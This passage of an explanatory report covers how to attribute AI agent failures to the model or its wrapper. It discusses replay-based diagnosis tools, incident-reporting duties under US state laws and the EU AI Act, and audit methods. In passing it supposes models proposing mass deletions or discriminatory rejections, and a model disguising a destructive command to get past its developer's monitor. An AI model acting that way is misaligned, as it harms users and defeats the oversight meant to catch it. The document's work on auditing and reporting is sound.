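Replaying a run provides better evidence than reading its transcript. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) keeps everything before a step fixed, has the model choose that step again, and lets the run continue, repeating this many times. If the rate of bad outcomes falls, the step mattered. But redoing an early step also changes everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear important. Shah therefore names the latest step at which a new choice makes a clear difference.

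When two steps cause a failure together, these effects overlap. In one of Shah's tests, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, which each did 30% of the time when chosen again. Choosing the first step again also replaces the second, so the rate of bad outcomes falls from 1 to $0.3^2 = 0.09$, an effect of 0.91. Choosing only the second again gives an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, but the whole effect is only 0.91. Shah's alternative is the Shapley value, which averages each step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed. It gave 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 each. Unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees, Shapley values add up to a total.

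The method can also replace a tool result, edit the context or substitute another model, which would let an investigator test the wrapper's role as well as the model's. Shah tested it only on small artificial examples with known causes, and it does not yet work with real tools that have lasting effects.

*ReplayRCA* uses replay to grade other models' diagnoses. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs from a simulated online shop and proposed one replacement action for each. Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo, though none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was decisive, but ranked only eighth at repairing the runs. Agreement about the cause is therefore a poor substitute for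 testing it. A successful repair doesn't necessarily identify the original cause either, since a later action can sometimes undo an earlier mistake.

*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, the system most directly concerned with wrappers. HarnessFix links each step of a run to the code, prompt or tool description that shaped it, identifies the responsible step and part of the wrapper, and writes a repair. On 80 failures that people had labelled, it identified the right step 85.0% of the time, compared with 55.0% when it had only the raw record.

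All 80 failures in the test were caused by the wrapper, so the test cannot show whether HarnessFix would recognise a failure caused by the model. In one of HarnessFix's examples, a model requested a payment without the recipient's email address, although the instructions in its context required one. The wrapper hid the resulting error, recorded a success and let the agent finish. HarnessFix attributed the failure to the wrapper because it hid the error and accepted the result. Both the model's omission and the hidden error contributed to the failure. An investigator has to consider both, although a developer who only wants to repair the wrapper can ignore the omission.

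HarnessFix's repairs also suggest that a flaw in a wrapper depends partly on the model using it. On one benchmark, repairs based on the failures of GPT-5 mini, an older model, raised its score by 18.4 points but four other models' scores by only 5.5 to 9.5. When HarnessFix repaired the wrapper separately for each of those four models, their scores rose by 14.5 to 17.7 points.

| Method | Evidence | Possible answers | Best reported result |
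|---|---|---|---|
| DeFA | Record of the run | An agent, a step and a type of error | 52.7% of exact steps on Who&When, 80.3% on a sample of Who&When Pro |
| Causal Agent Replay | Many reruns from each step | The steps that changed the outcome | Recovered the causes in artificial examples |
| ReplayRCA | Record of the run, then a replay | A step and a replacement action | 51.3 points more success than the placebo |
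| HarnessFix | Record of the run and the wrapper's code | A step and a part of the wrapper | 85.0% of steps in 80 wrapper failures |

None of these tests measures how often a method correctly chooses between the model and the wrapper. A fair test would include failures from both and confirm each cause by changing one component at a time. Until such a test exists, these tools are better for choosing which runs to investigate than for deciding who was at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts tentative automatic labels for minor, temporary failures, but asks that a named person decide when the finding would assign responsibility to an organisation.

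## Reporting incidents and auditing systems that include a wrapper

A company may have to report an incident within 72 hours, but a full investigation can take weeks. At the deadline, the company knows what was damaged but not whether the model or the wrapper was at fault. Some laws define a reportable incident by what a model did and others by what a whole system caused, so one law may require a company to report an event that another does not cover.

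Two versions of the customer-records example show the difference. In the first, the model proposes deleting every customer's record and the guard blocks the call. In the second, the model proposes deleting only the records of customers who last ordered before 2019, which company policy allows, but a fault in the wrapper changes the date to 2024 and the database deletes records the company meant to keep.

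### Three state laws about models

California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. All three laws place the duty to report on a "frontier developer", a person or company that trains a general-purpose model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations.

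AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the law, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

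The same list appears in the New York Assembly's version of the State Senate's final *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

A blocked proposal causes no harm, so only the fourth kind can cover it. It would qualify if, for example, the model had disguised a destructive command as a routine backup to get it past its developer's monitor. An openly written `delete_records` call would not qualify, however many records it named. The wording also covers only the developer's own controls, so if the model disguised the call to get past a guard that a customer had written, the developer would arguably have nothing to report. Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count either, which excludes most of the attempts that safety testers record.

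The harm in the second case is far too small to be catastrophic. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. If the deleted records had listed hospital patients' allergies, and 60 patients had died because doctors no longer had them, the incident would meet the threshold for deaths but still wouldn't qualify, because an accidental deletion is not one of these acts.

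All three laws also exclude harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. They don't define a material contribution. By the "but for" test, the model did contribute, because without its call the wrapper would have had no date to change. But if that were enough, the exclusion would hardly ever apply, so a court would probably look for something more, such as a proposal that was dangerous in itself. A developer who wanted to rely on the exclusion would need a log showing both the date in the model's call and the date the wrapper changed it to.

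Loss of control, by contrast, has no minimum number of deaths, and the exclusion for other software doesn't apply to it. A single death from the missing allergies could be enough if a wrapper changing a date counts as a loss of control over the model. The laws don't define that term either, but it more naturally describes a model that people can no longer direct, whereas this model wrote the call they wanted.

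If the event is reportable, the model's developer must report it but may never hear of it. The company that wrote the wrapper has no duty to report unless it also trained the model. It can still report voluntarily, because the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page accepts reports from the public.

Writing a wrapper does not make a company a frontier developer, but training a model through one might. The $10^{26}$ operations include the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model has arguably trained a frontier model itself.

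California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours, a marked departure from California's rule according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses the reasonable-belief test. In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer who doesn't yet know which component failed can file on time and amend the report later.

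The states' reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The laws don't require a developer to report the wrapper, its version or the guard's decision. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, so outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether the model or the wrapper was responsible.

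These laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, a rule that may do more for accurate attribution. A developer could break it by publishing the rate at which cyberattacks succeeded behind a guard as the model's own tendency to attempt them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

### The EU's rule about systems

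The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The wrapper is part of the system, so the definition applies whichever component failed. However, the general duty to report falls only on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring.

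An agent that clears out old customer records is not on that list, so the provider would not have to report either case under this rule. The second case might still have to be reported under EU data protection law, which treats the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The company would have 72 hours to notify the authority unless the loss was unlikely to put people's rights at risk.

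Suppose instead that the agent screens job applicants. If the model proposes rejecting everyone over 50 and the guard stops it, no applicant is harmed and there is no serious incident. If the model proposes inviting all qualified applicants and a wrapper fault discards those over 50, the system has probably broken EU rules against discrimination. The provider would then have to report it, usually within 15 days, even though the model made no error.

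| Law | Harmful proposal, blocked | Harmless proposal, made harmful by the wrapper | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Only if the model used deception against its developer's controls and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Only if the harm was catastrophic and the model materially contributed, or if it counts as a loss of control that killed or injured someone | The frontier model's developer |
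| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Yes, if it led to one of the listed harms | The system's provider |

In the European Union, the authority that receives a report can depend on who made each component. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, providers report to the EU's AI Office if the same company or group developed both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. Exceptions include regulated products. A company that builds a hiring agent on another company's model reports to a national authority.

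The amendment also postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The provisions it did not postpone have applied since August 2, 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article on incident reports was not postponed, but it has little to apply to until the classification rules take effect. Systems put on the market before those rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A new model or a rewritten guard might count as a significant change, but the amendment gives no test for this.

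High-risk systems will also have to log events automatically, including those that help identify when the system may present a risk. A blocked rejection of everyone over 50 seems to be such an event, so a provider may have to log it without having to report it. The Act doesn't specifically require separate entries for proposed and executed actions, so a provider's log might not show whether the model or the wrapper rejected the older applicants.

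Before telling the authorities, a provider investigating an incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Swapping the wrapper to see whether the failure persists could do that, so the provider should make the swap in a copy of the system.

Under one EU rule, the wrapper sold with a model could determine whether the sale is lawful. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned certain systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If this is not the system's purpose, the provider breaks the ban only if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The EU's examples of safeguards include refusal training, which changes the model, and prompt guardrails and output filters, which are parts of a wrapper.

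### When a company that changes a system becomes its provider

The duties in the EU's AI Act fall on the provider, and changing a wrapper can make a company the provider. A company takes on that role if it puts its name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider's assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose.

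A customer who adds a rule to a hiring agent has probably not made a substantial modification if the supplier assessed the agent on the assumption that customers would add their own rules. Removing the step where a person reviews each rejection probably is a substantial modification, because the Act requires human oversight. A company can also change an agent's purpose without new code, for example by prompting a general office agent to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

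The original provider then stops being the provider of that system. Under the amended rules, it still has to give the new provider sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But these duties don't apply if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. In that case, the company with the office agent could be responsible for a system whose model it can't examine.

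Under a separate rule, companies that supply a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models, so it doesn't apply to the developers of an open-source wrapper but may apply to the developer of an open-weight model. Breaching this rule or the original provider's duty to cooperate can lead to a fine. The system's provider could use the agreement to require notice before the supplier changes the model or the code that parses its tool calls, since either change can alter what the system executes.

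### Reporting and paying

A duty to report an incident is separate from liability for the damage. If 60 patients died because a wrapper changed a date, the state laws might not require a report, but the company that ran the wrapper could still owe compensation. A developer might have to report that its model used deception to attack the developer's monitor, even if the monitor stopped the attack and nobody could claim compensation.

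New York's law does not let injured people sue for violations of it, but it leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. A developer can therefore report an incident and later argue in court that a customer's wrapper caused it. The Illinois bill, in the version engrossed before final passage, also rules out private lawsuits under it and preserves other remedies, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

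New York's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to report, and up to $3 million for each later one. These fines are for breaking the rules, not for causing harm, and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers also have to report.

In the EU, poor records may make a damages claim harder for a company to defend against. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective. A company that kept no record of what its wrapper changed may also struggle to show that the fault lay in a supplier's model.

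### How driving regulators count overrides

Road-safety regulators faced the same problem earlier, because a human driver can override an automated car moments before a crash. Two American reporting schemes dealt with it in different ways.

A federal order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued in 2021 and amended in June 2025 requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began. The order doesn't assign fault, but it keeps these crashes on record even if the system hands control back two seconds before impact.

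A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever a model's proposal led to serious harm, even if a person or a wrapper changed the action before it ran. The rule would cover the case where the wrapper changed 2019 to 2024, and the company could file a report without first deciding whether the model had materially contributed to the harm.

The federal order does not cover cases where a driver took control and prevented a crash, but California's disengagement reports did. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time the technology failed or the test driver had to take control for safety. The counts were hard to compare because companies judged differently which takeovers were necessary and tested on roads of varying difficulty. The reports also gave companies a reason to discourage test drivers from taking control as a precaution.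 In 2025 the department proposed replacing disengagement reports with reports of particular system failures.

A count of blocked proposals would have the same weakness. In the earlier safety test example, a guard blocked 68 proposals and stopped 48 of 50 forbidden deletions. Suppose the developer loosened it so that it stopped only 30 of the 50 and blocked nothing by mistake. The number of "near misses" would fall from 68 to 30, while the number of forbidden deletions that ran would rise from 2 to 20.

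Regulators could learn more from full records of the most serious blocked proposals than from a count of all blocked proposals. Each record would need to include the proposed call, the version of the rule that stopped it and, where possible, the result of running the call on a copy of the system. If a regulator also wants rates of blocked proposals, it needs the number of runs and some measure of their difficulty.

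### What incident databases record

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. It includes events that nearly caused harm, so a blocked proposal could qualify. Its entries name the AI systems involved and the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties. One of its classification schemes records a system's goal, the technology it used and the technical failure, and separates known facts from possible ones.

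That separation is useful because journalists rarely have access to a wrapper's logs. But a single "developer" field cannot distinguish the maker of a model from the maker of its wrapper, and a news summary may name the wrong one, as happened in a report about Cursor. A database could reduce this confusion with separate fields for the model, the wrapper, their versions, the proposed action, the executed action and whoever granted the permissions. Most of these fields would stay blank at first, but readers would at least be less likely to assume that someone had established the model's part in the incident.

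### An auditor's sequence

An auditor first defines what is being audited by recording the exact versions of the model, wrapper, guard rules, instructions and tool list, along with the permissions of every account the agent can use. A supplier that hosts the model may change it but keep the same name. The auditor can check for this by sending the same prompts at the start and end of the audit and comparing the distributions of answers, since individual answers vary by chance.

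The next step is to obtain the proposed and executed actions and check whether the log is reliable. The auditor can have the wrapper make 20 known edits in a copy of the system and check that the log records both versions of each edited call. Comparing the wrapper's log with the database's log can reveal actions that the wrapper never recorded.

The auditor then samples real runs. Suppose there were 10,000, and the guard intervened in 400. A sample of 100 of those 400 would show how often the guard had been right to intervene, but it could not show what the guard had missed. The auditor therefore also needs runs without an intervention. If 300 of them contain no forbidden action, the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

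$$1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

Up to about 96 of the 9,600 runs without an intervention could therefore contain a forbidden action. The auditor should report that limit along with the zero.

After that, the auditor runs the same test cases with the guard on and off, using a copy of the system so that unguarded actions do no damage. The access the auditor has determines which claims the results can support:

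| What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can estimate |
|---|---|
| Final outcomes | How often the system finished its tasks or caused visible harm |
| Executed actions as well | How often forbidden actions took effect |
| Proposals and guard decisions as well | How often the model attempted forbidden actions with the guard running, and how often the guard was right |
| The system with its guard switched off | How the model behaves in this wrapper without the guard |
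| The model in other wrappers | Whether the finding depends on this wrapper |

Finally, the auditor limits the conclusion to the configuration examined. For example, the auditor could conclude that this version of the model, behind these versions of the wrapper and guard, attempted 12 forbidden deletions in 500 specified cases, and that none were executed. "The agent is safe" would be too broad. The conclusion should also list the changes that would require a new test. A yearly audit can go out of date quickly, because a wrapper's behaviour may change from one day to the next, as Qwen Code's did.

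From 2028, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party each year to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor does not have to test a model or attribute any action.

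The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security or confidentiality, the developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't mention running the model or switching off a guard. An auditor could argue that such access is necessary if the developer's published framework commits it to testing with and without safeguards, because a large developer must comply with that framework. The audit report must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish a copy with appropriate redactions.

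Some outside evaluators already describe their access. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI had given it full reasoning traces for some of GPT-5's outputs and answered questions about the model's development. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. It tested the model in its own agent wrappers, so it measured GPT-5's behavior in those wrappers, not in OpenAI's products. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra likewise listed which of the tested variants had safeguards.
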